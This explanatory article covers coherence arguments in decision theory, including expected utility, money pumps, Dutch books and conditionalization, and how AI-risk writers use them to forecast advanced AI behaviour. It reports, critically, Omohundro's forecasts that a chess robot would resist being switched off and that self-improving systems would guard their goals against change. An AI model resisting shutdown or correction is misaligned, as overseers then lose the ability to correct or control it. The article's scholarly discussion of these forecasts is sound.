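# Coherence Arguments: Must Capable Agents Act on Consistent Probabilities and Utilities?

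## Preferences, probabilities and the argument from avoidable loss

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The arguments conclude that an agent whose choices fit no single set of probabilities and utilities will, in some situation, choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another it had. Philosophers, statisticians and economists worked out the central results between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly as an account of what it takes to be rational. Since 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same results to forecast how very capable AI systems will behave. They argue that such a system, whatever its design, will act as if it valued every outcome on a single scale and used one consistent set of probabilities.

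### Preference, credence and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as high as B. If it does not also rank B at least as high as A, it strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice.

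Choices often have uncertain results, so the theory also needs lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The probabilities may be physical chances, like those of a roulette wheel, or credences, which are an agent's degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1.

A utility is a number that measures how desirable an agent finds an outcome compared with others. It is not an amount of money. In an example from Daniel Bernoulli, writing in 1738, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

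EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in *s*, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in *s*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella to carry has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not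 enough to settle a risky choice, which also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to use lotteries to measure the gaps between ranked options. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 4 means nothing on its own and can't be compared with another agent's 4.

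### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

This method of measurement assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this assumption follows from four conditions on preferences alone.

| Axiom | What it requires, for any lotteries X, Y and Z | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both. | A charity either ranks teaching two more people to read above or below helping two more people live to sixty, or it rates them exactly equal. |
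| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. | Someone who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them. | A traveller would swap a sure trip to Bangkok for a 99% chance of Cardiff and a 1% chance of Amsterdam, but not for the reverse odds. |
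| Independence | If X ≻ Y, the agent still prefers X after mixing both options with Z in the same proportion. | Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so *au + b* serves as well as *u* for any positive *a* (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

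The proof reduces every lottery to one between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Given the other axioms, continuity implies that the agent finds each outcome exactly as good as some lottery between those two cities, and the chance of Cardiff in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent makes the whole neither better nor worse. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, for example, so an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff becomes a lottery with a (0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.875 chance of Cardiff. This chance is the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where it is larger.

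Results of this type are called representation theorems. They prove that preferences that meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later derived them from preferences too. He treated an agent's preference for betting on one event over another as a sign that it thinks the first more likely. An agent is coherent if its choices maximize expected utility under one probability function and one utility function.

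The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes that an agent violating one of its axioms has no utility function whose expected value represents its preferences. It does not establish that such an agent loses anything, because it does not involve trades, opponents or resources that the agent might waste. Thornley (2023) makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems*, criticizing the literature on AI for often citing the theorem as if it proved that incoherent agents lose things they value. The forum essay *AI prediction case study 5*, for example, presents the theorem as showing that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that does not maximize expected utility.

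### From broken axioms to avoidable loss

In coherence arguments, an agent suffers an avoidable loss when it follows a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated when another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A driver who pays to use a toll road that is no faster, safer or more pleasant than the free road beside it follows a dominated strategy. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home when taking it has higher expected utility does not, because on a dry day the walker is better off without it. Avoiding dominated strategies is thus a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. It is also hard to dispute, because we can see the driver's mistake without knowing how the driver weighs time against comfort. Coherence arguments try to get from the weaker requirement to the stronger one by showing that only an agent that maximizes expected utility can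 be sure of avoiding dominated strategies.

The link between inconsistency and loss first appeared in work on betting. Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, observed that a person whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 1955, Donald Davidson and colleagues published an early version of the argument for preferences, that someone whose preferences run in a circle will pay to trade around it. These were arguments about what a rational person would do.

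Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, used these arguments to predict how machines would behave. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that an AI system with a complicated history need not obey a list of axioms merely because economists find them reasonable. Omohundro said a stronger argument would show that violating the axioms leaves the system worse off. He therefore restated them in terms of "vulnerabilities", flaws that use up a system's space, time, matter or usable energy without any benefit from the system's own point of view. He then asserted that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) extended the forecast to the goals such systems would share. Thornley traces the claim about exploitation in the AI literature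 to Omohundro's 2007 paper on the subject, and finds that the derivation there leaves out both completeness and continuity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument from 2015, largely on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines these as theorems showing that beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It lists the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem beside the betting results, although that theorem contains no penalty. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that many separate results point towards expected utility. In a footnote, he concedes that the essay's own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not theorems themselves.

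The philosopher Adam Bales set the reasoning out explicitly, in order to criticize it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides it into three premises:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people make useful predictions about what it will do.

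If the first two premises hold, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms and so, by the representation theorem, will act as if it maximized expected utility. Exploitability is a demanding premise because it needs four separate arguments, and philosophers dispute the one for completeness in particular. The case for avoidance is that developers, driven by competition, and eventually AI systems themselves will work to make AI competent. This case assumes that being exploitable makes an AI less competent. The conclusion follows without informativeness, but it would then be of little use, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

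Bales rejects all three premises as they stand but thinks weaker versions may hold. The third premise already matters for the best-known forecasts. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicts that a carelessly designed chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, since a robot that is off wins no more games. That prediction depends on the assumption that the robot values winning future games, as well as on coherence. A robot that ranked obeying its off switch above any number of victories would be just as coherent and would let people turn it off.

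### Three conclusions and two readings

Writers use this material to support three different claims, and the evidence that bears on one may not bear on another.

The claim that rationality requires coherence is about how agents ought to choose, so evidence that people are incoherent does not refute it. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the claim for all four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real decisions, but this does not settle whether people should follow it.

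The claim that advanced AI will be coherent is a prediction, and a norm cannot establish it. The prediction needs some process that pushes real systems towards coherence, and the benefits of becoming more coherent have to justify the resources required. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents with exploitable inconsistencies, but considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation, as does searching over every possible course of events. A system could therefore fall short of coherence because perfect coherence takes too much computation, even if the norm is correct.

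Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* defends the more modest claim that advanced AI will look coherent to human observers. The article accepts that no limited agent can be perfectly coherent. Suppose someone asks a system how probable a mathematical statement is, and later asks how probable it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true. The second answer should not be higher than the first, but it may be if the lemma leads the system towards a proof. The article predicts that people will be unable to foresee any large lapse of this kind, because a flaw easy enough for them to foresee would also be easy enough for the system to remove. Since this claim is about what observers can detect, it could be true of a system full of inconsistencies that nobody can find.

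Each of the two claims about AI also has a stronger and a weaker reading. Under the stronger reading, the system contains a credence function and a utility function, calculates each option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest. Under the weaker reading, it only chooses as if it did. Bales adopts the weaker reading and interprets preferences as dispositions to choose, on the grounds that this is enough for prediction. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator who funds every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every measure that costs more than $600,000. If no measure falls in between, the choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, and the administrator may never have thought of any figure.

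The theorem supports only the weaker reading. Omohundro went further and predicted that self-improving systems would write down their goals as explicit utility functions and guard them against change. He argued that a system that plans to modify itself must make its present goals clear if later versions are to serve them. This argument is about self-modification and would need defending even if every incoherent agent were certain to lose.

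## Trades that exploit inconsistent preferences

### Preferences that run in a circle

The simplest money pump exploits an agent with circular preferences. In an example from Arbital, a traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will always pay $50 for a taxi to a city they like better than the one they are in. Starting in Berkeley, they take three rides and end up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. If they always prefer more money to less, taking the three rides is a dominated strategy, because they could have stayed in Berkeley and kept the $150.

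Circular preferences can arise in ordinary ways. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

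To exploit such an agent, someone has to get it to give something up. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another does so by some margin, and so will give up at least a little to get the option they prefer. The sacrifice can be money or anything else the agent cares about, including accepting a small chance of losing something.

### Agents that look ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a traveller who sees the circle coming can stop partway. A fair test does have to let the traveller know every offer in advance, because losing to someone with more information is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, show how such an agent escapes when only the last trade costs anything. In the taxi example, suppose that the first two rides are free, that the ride from San Jose to Berkeley costs $50,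 and that refusing a ride ends the offers. The traveller can use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones:

1. In San Jose, the traveller would pay $50 to return to Berkeley.
2. In San Francisco, accepting the ride to San Jose would therefore mean ending up in Berkeley with $50 less. The traveller prefers to stay in San Francisco.
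3. In Berkeley, accepting the first ride would therefore mean ending up in San Francisco, which the traveller prefers to Berkeley.

The traveller takes one free ride, refuses the next and loses nothing. In *Money Pumps* (2001), Sobel likewise finds that a well-informed agent who uses backward induction loses nothing to the first of the paper's two pumps.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz replied to the objection with a pump that relies on a persistent exploiter. In the taxi version, the driver makes three offers in all, each for the next ride around the circle from wherever the traveller is. If the traveller refuses a ride, the driver offers it again.

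At the third offer, the traveller accepts whatever the ride is, because it leads to a city they prefer. At the second offer, they are either in San Francisco or still in Berkeley. From San Francisco, accepting leads to San Jose and then to Berkeley with $50 less, while refusing leads only to San Jose. They accept because they prefer Berkeley to San Jose even with $50 less. From Berkeley, accepting leads to San Francisco and then San Jose, while refusing leads only to San Francisco. They prefer San Jose, so they accept there too. At the first offer, therefore, accepting leads to Berkeley with $50 less and refusing leads to San Jose. The traveller accepts and ends up back in Berkeley with $50 less, although they foresaw every step.

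This argument relies on the prediction that the traveller would choose sensibly after refusing the first ride, but it also implies that refusing would be irrational. Someone who has made one irrational choice may have reason to expect more of them, and without the prediction, the comparison at the first offer fails.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz close the gap with their Upfront Money Pump. The driver makes at most three offers in Berkeley, and accepting any of them ends the dealings. The table is easiest to follow from the bottom row up.

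| Offer | Result of accepting | Predicted result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $50 to stay and hear no more offers | Berkeley with $50 less | San Jose | Accept |
| Second: free ride to San Jose | San Jose | San Francisco | Accept |
| Third: free ride to San Francisco | San Francisco | Berkeley | Accept |

The traveller pays $50 to stay in Berkeley, when refusing all three offers would have kept them there for nothing.

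This pump needs the weaker assumption that the traveller remains rational, and trusts their own future rationality, as long as they have made only rational choices so far. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The traveller would then still trust their own judgment at the second. If refusing the second were also rational, they would accept the third and end up in San Francisco. But they prefer San Jose, so refusing the second can't be rational, and they would accept it. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to San Jose, which they like less than being in Berkeley and $50 poorer. So refusing the first offer is not rational.

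If the traveller still prefers the better option whenever it costs only one cent more, a longer chain of offers makes them pay over $1,000,000 at the first step. The exploiter can also take advantage of longer circles of preferences by adding an offer for each extra option.

Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that an agent with circular preferences could protect itself by avoiding any option that might lead to a result it would not pick from the full list. Berkeley with $50 less is such a result, since Berkeley is also on the list. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to a traveller who follows this rule. If they refuse to pay, they can expect to end up in San Jose, which is worse by their own preferences.

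### From circles to transitivity

Transitivity also rules out some patterns that contain no circle of strict preferences. Suppose the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose and San Jose to San Francisco, but is indifferent between San Francisco and Berkeley. Gustafsson turns this pattern into a strict circle by attaching a small cost to Berkeley. If the cost is low enough, say $1, the traveller still prefers Berkeley to San Jose. But the $1 should break the tie between Berkeley and San Francisco, so the traveller now prefers San Francisco, and the Upfront Money Pump applies.

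Gustafsson concedes that the tie-breaking step is itself a special case of transitivity, so a critic might say that the argument assumes part of what it sets out to prove. He therefore offers an alternative using three gambles on the same random draw:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Berkeley | San Jose | San Francisco |
| G2 | San Jose | San Francisco | Berkeley |
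| G3 | San Francisco | Berkeley | San Jose |

G1 gives the traveller something at least as good as G2 does for every result of the draw, and something better for two of them. The same kind of comparison favours G2 over G3 and G3 over G1. So an agent that prefers a gamble when it is never worse and sometimes better will strictly prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. This argument assumes that the agent compares gambles result by result, but not that $1 breaks a tie.

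Neither argument covers a traveller who has no preference between San Francisco and Berkeley but is not indifferent between them either. Gustafsson rules out this case by appealing to the completeness axiom. The full argument for transitivity therefore requires completeness, although the money pump against circles of strict preference does not.

### The Allais gambles and the two pennies

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate independence, the axiom about mixing two lotteries with a third. Arbital gives a simplified version in which two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99.

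| Gamble | Wins nothing | Wins $1 million | Wins $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | never | 00–99 (100%) | never |
| 1B | 00–09 (10%) | never | 10–99 (90%) |
| 2A | 00–89 (90%) | 90–99 (10%) | never |
| 2B | 00–90 (91%) | never | 91–99 (9%) |

Most people choose 1A over 1B, and most choose 2B over 2A. No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the two preferences require:

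1A over 1B: u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

2B over 2A: 0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million)

Multiplying the second line by 10 gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction doesn't depend on the size of the prizes, and risk aversion that comes from valuing the first million more than later ones doesn't remove it.

The choices violate independence because the second pair of gambles is a 10% chance of playing the first pair and a 90% chance of winning nothing. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky says the decision depends on whether an extra $4 million would improve the chooser's life at least one-ninth as much as the first $1 million. If it would, the chooser should take 1B and 2B, and otherwise 1A and 2A.

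Arbital describes how an agent with the common pattern of preferences loses money. A switch determines whether the agent plays 2A or 2B. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B because it prefers 2B. The exploiter then rolls the first die, which gives the tens digit.

If this die shows anything but 9, the agent wins nothing wherever the switch is, and it has lost a penny. If the die shows 9, the second die will determine whether the number is 90 or one from 91 to 99. With the switch at B, the agent now has a 10% chance of nothing and a 90% chance of $5 million, which is gamble 1B. At A, it would have $1 million for certain, which is gamble 1A. It prefers 1A, so it pays a second penny to move the switch back. It then collects $1 million minus two cents, so whatever the dice show, it ends up at least a penny worse off than if it had left the switch alone.

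An agent that looks ahead can avoid this loss, as the traveller could. It foresees that it will move the switch back after a 9, so it would gain nothing by paying the first penny, and it refuses. To exploit this agent, the exploiter must again ask for payment first, as in Gustafsson's pump for independence. In the dice version, the switch starts at B, and the exploiter offers to lock it there for a penny. If the agent refuses and the first die shows 9, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to A for free. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing 2A. It prefers 2B even at the cost of a penny, so it pays. It could have kept 2B for nothing by refusing both offers.

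Yudkowsky considers the reply that certainty is valuable in itself. Knowing what will happen does help people plan, but in this version the game starts a minute later, so there is nothing to plan. He accepts that someone may also value the feeling of certainty during that minute, but doubts that it is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. Counting that feeling as part of the outcome raises the question of how much an observer may redescribe an agent's choices to make them consistent.

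### Agents that keep to a plan

The money pumps that work even against agents that look ahead all depend on the agent expecting to abandon a plan. In his theory of resolute choice, set out in a 1990 book, Edward McClennen proposes that an agent can choose the best plan at the start and carry it out, even where it would otherwise choose differently. A resolute agent with the Allais preferences plans to refuse both of the exploiter's offers, so it keeps the switch at B after a 9 and loses nothing.

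*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this escape using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out the plans it makes and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. The essay points out that an agent that meets only the first condition can violate independence without being exploited. The essay is wrong, however, to claim that agents who use backward induction are immune to money pumps. The agent that pays a penny to lock the switch uses backward induction, and it pays because it correctly predicts its own later choice.

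Gustafsson answers McClennen by asking what happens when the resolute agent sees a 9 and leaves the switch at B. If the agent still prefers, all things considered, to move the switch, then leaving it is irrational. If the agent now prefers 1B to 1A, it no longer has the preferences that the pump is meant to show are irrational. If it has made itself unable to move the switch, it has used an option that the original problem did not contain, and the exploiter could charge a high price for it. The agent may instead value keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because by then the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

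These replies are stronger as claims about rationality than as predictions. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales treats them for AI, then an agent that leaves the switch alone is not acting against its preferences, because its choice between 1A and 1B depends on how it came to face them. Gustafsson's final reply also relies on a judgment about what it makes sense to care about, and an AI system offered these trades need not share that judgment.

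Lara Buchak's theory and the rank-dependent theory that John Quiggin proposed in 1982 reject independence and allow an agent to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Allais's gambles illustrate this. In Gustafsson's dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

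Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent multiplies each step up in utility by the square of the probability of reaching at least that level. The certain million is worth 1 and the alternative is worth (0.99² × 1) + (0.10² × 1) = 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. In the second choice, the 11% chance is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% chance is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million. The agent follows one consistent rule in making this pair of choices, which no expected utility maximizer can make.

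Gustafsson's reply to such theories is a money pump built from the same four gambles. A coin toss will give the agent the less preferred gamble from one of two pairs: the 11% chance of $1 million on heads, or the risky alternative to the certain $1 million on tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap it for the preferred gamble in that pair for two pennies, and the agent will accept. Before the toss, however, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. The agent foresees paying two pennies for chances it already has, so it pays one penny in advance to prevent the later offer. It could have kept its original position for free by refusing every offer.

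This pump does not assume independence. Apart from backward induction, it relies mainly on the principle that an agent prefers a gamble to one with the same chances of slightly worse prizes, and Buchak accepts a stronger version of that principle. Gustafsson lists Buchak among those who object that the free plan is not open to the agent, because the agent cannot make its future self refuse the swap. He answers that the agent's own preferences make the plan unavailable. That answer works against an agent that re-evaluates its options after the toss, but a resolute agent with the same attitude to risk would refuse the swap.

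Updateless agents can avoid the trade in a similar way. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it learns anything, and continues to judge its actions by that policy afterwards. When the first die shows 9, an ordinary agent ignores the nine rolls in ten that did not happen and compares 1A with 1B. An updateless agent still compares 2A with 2B, so it has no reason to move the switch. Unlike a resolute agent, which overrides a new preference, it never forms one. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that updateless agents that violate independence may have the least reason of any agents to change how they make decisions.

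Gustafsson would reply that what can no longer happen should not matter. He considers an example from Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between the children, but would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them directly. After the coin favours Abigail, she still wants Abigail to have it. Machina takes this to show that a rational agent may care about what could have happened but didn't. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that getting a treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it by favouritism. His answer explains the mother's choice, but it doesn't show that every agent must ignore what might have happened.

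The case for independence therefore rests on the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Gustafsson defends that assumption as a requirement of reason. The wish to avoid sure losses does not establish it, since an updateless agent can violate independence without incurring one. But being updateless does not itself cause such violations. Updateless decision theory usually ranks policies by expected utility, and an agent that does this chooses policies coherently.

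### Continuity and very small risks

An agent violates continuity when it refuses any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome in exchange for a modest gain. For example, someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death to get the second bar. Most people would find this preference reasonable at first sight, but they accept tiny risks of death for small benefits whenever they cross a road to get to a shop.

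Bales, following Gustafsson, works out what such an agent will pay. The possible outcomes are two candy bars (A), one candy bar (B) and death (C). The agent prefers A to B by enough that it also prefers A minus a penny to B. It prefers B to every gamble between A and C. By transitivity, it prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to exchange a gamble with a 10% risk of C for a guaranteed A, and it will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.01% or any smaller amount.

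The agent does not suffer a sure loss, because there is always some chance that paying the penny prevents C. Bales calls this weaker problem "quasi-exploitability" and concludes that nobody has produced an exploitability argument for continuity. Gustafsson agrees that his argument is not quite a money pump. He also cites a rule that first minimizes the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no series of trades can cause it a sure loss.

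To reach continuity, Gustafsson has to assume that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. He finds this compelling but less certain than the principle that one should not pay for what one could keep for free, and he allows that infinite differences in value might justify the payment. Bales describes an AI designed to promote wellbeing that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a fixed amount to avoid even a tiny chance of that outcome.

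Bales points out that such an AI would not necessarily be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more for its goal elsewhere. He suggests that forecasters could either use formal models without the continuity axiom or keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption. Models without it allow for agents that no single utility function describes, such as one that pursues a second goal only when its first is not at stake.

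### What the pumps assume

The pumps place different demands on how the agent reasons over time, and some rely on axioms that other pumps must first establish.

| Target | How the agent must choose over time | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi circle and two-penny switch | It judges each offer as if no others will follow | It will pay a little for what it prefers |
| Strict circles, with repeated offers | It uses backward induction, even about what it would do after an irrational choice | Same as above |
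| Strict circles and reversed preferences like those in the dice game, with payment first | It uses backward induction and trusts its future choices after rational ones; only what can still happen matters | Same as above |
| All violations of transitivity | Same as for payment first | Completeness; either small costs break ties or the agent compares gambles result by result |
| All violations of independence | Same as for payment first | Completeness and transitivity; a better prize at the same odds makes a gamble better |
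| Violations of continuity | A single trade is enough | Completeness, transitivity and independence; no fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in risk |

Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrational behaviour in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He does not claim that agents with circular preferences will often meet someone who exploits them, or that they would do better without those preferences.

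Completeness matters most for the argument, because Gustafsson's full cases for the other three axioms all assume it. His money pumps against strict circles and outright reversals of preference would still work on an agent with incomplete preferences, but they alone do not establish transitivity or independence in the form the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

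## From betting losses to probabilities

The money pumps all use gambles with stated odds, such as the roll of two dice, but most real decisions come without odds. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has only a credence that it will rain, so an argument for maximizing expected utility must also explain why credences should behave like probabilities. The oldest explanation is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair according to the agent's credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

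### Bets on the rain

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker offers two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. By the agent's credences, each ticket is worth 60 cents, so the agent buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. The agent would collect 80 cents and then have to pay out $1.

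The Dutch book theorem is that whenever an agent's betting prices break a law of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. There are three basic laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for exploiting a breach of each:

- No credence is below 0. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then have to pay out on it as well.
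- A proposition that must be true has a credence of 1. An agent that sells a ticket on such a proposition for 90 cents loses 10 cents, because the ticket is sure to pay $1.
- If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that the first rain will fall in the morning and 0.3 that it will fall in the afternoon, but only 0.5 that it will fall in one or the other. It buys the two separate tickets for 60 cents and sells the combined ticket for 50. Whatever it wins on the first two it owes on the third, so it is 10 cents down.

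Similar bets constrain conditional credences. An agent's credence in rain given a falling barometer is its fair price for a ticket that is refunded if the barometer does not fall and otherwise pays $1 if it rains. That credence, multiplied by the credence that the barometer will fall, should equal the credence that both will happen. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses prices of 60 cents for one event, 70 cents for a second event given the first, and 20 cents for both, although the first two prices imply 42 cents for both. An agent that buys the first two tickets and sells the third loses 40 cents if the first event does not happen. If it does happen, the agent loses 10 cents whether or not the second event happens.

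John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. By the agent's own credences, any finite set of these bets has an expected value of zero, because each bet does. The expected value is an average of the possible results, so it can't be zero if every result is a loss. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek considers the case for the laws incomplete without this converse. If every agent faced sure losses, wanting to avoid them would be no reason to obey the laws.

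The restriction to finite sets is necessary. Hájek describes an example by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. Whatever her credences, each piece is worth taking regardless of which others she takes, but taking them all is a disaster.

### Bets before and after the evidence

These laws govern credences at a single time, while conditionalization is a rule for changing them. An agent that conditionalizes when it learns E adopts the credences it previously held conditional on E. The philosopher David Lewis gave a betting argument for this rule in *Why conditionalize?*, a course handout he wrote in 1972 and published in 1999.

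Suppose an agent will check a barometer in the morning. Its credence that the barometer will have fallen is 0.5. Its credence in rain given a fall is 0.8, but it plans to adopt a credence in rain of only 0.6 if it sees a fall. The evening before, a bookmaker sells it three tickets, each at a price that is fair by its credences.

| Ticket | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 cents | $1 if the barometer falls and it rains |
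| Second | 40 cents | 80 cents if the barometer does not fall |
| Third | 10 cents | 20 cents if the barometer falls |

The agent has spent 90 cents. If the barometer does not fall, only the second ticket pays, and the agent gets back 80 cents. If the barometer falls, the third ticket pays 20 cents, and the bookmaker offers to buy the first ticket for 60 cents. The agent's credence in rain is now 0.6, so it accepts and again gets back 80 cents, which means it loses 10 cents either way.

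The first two tickets together are an 80-cent bet on rain, refunded if the barometer does not fall. The agent buys this bet for 80 cents and sells it for 60. The third ticket spreads the loss across both outcomes. If the agent planned to move to a credence above 0.8, the bookmaker would make the same trades in the opposite direction. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no such strategy works against an agent that conditionalizes.

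*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) states Lewis's result in terms of two decisions, one before the evidence arrives and one after. The agent's credences lead it to choose a dominated strategy, meaning options that are certain to turn out worse than others it had. If the agent can foresee which way its credence will move, an even simpler pair of bets has the same result.

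Lewis's argument assumes that the agent knows in advance what it might learn, that these possible lessons exclude one another, and that it will learn whichever is true. The barometer example meets these conditions, but *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) discusses one that does not. Someone about to open their eyes will see a real hand, an illusion of a hand, or no hand. According to some philosophers, a person who sees a real hand learns that there is a hand, while a person under the illusion learns only that there seems to be one. These lessons do not exclude one another, because there also seems to be a hand when the hand is real.

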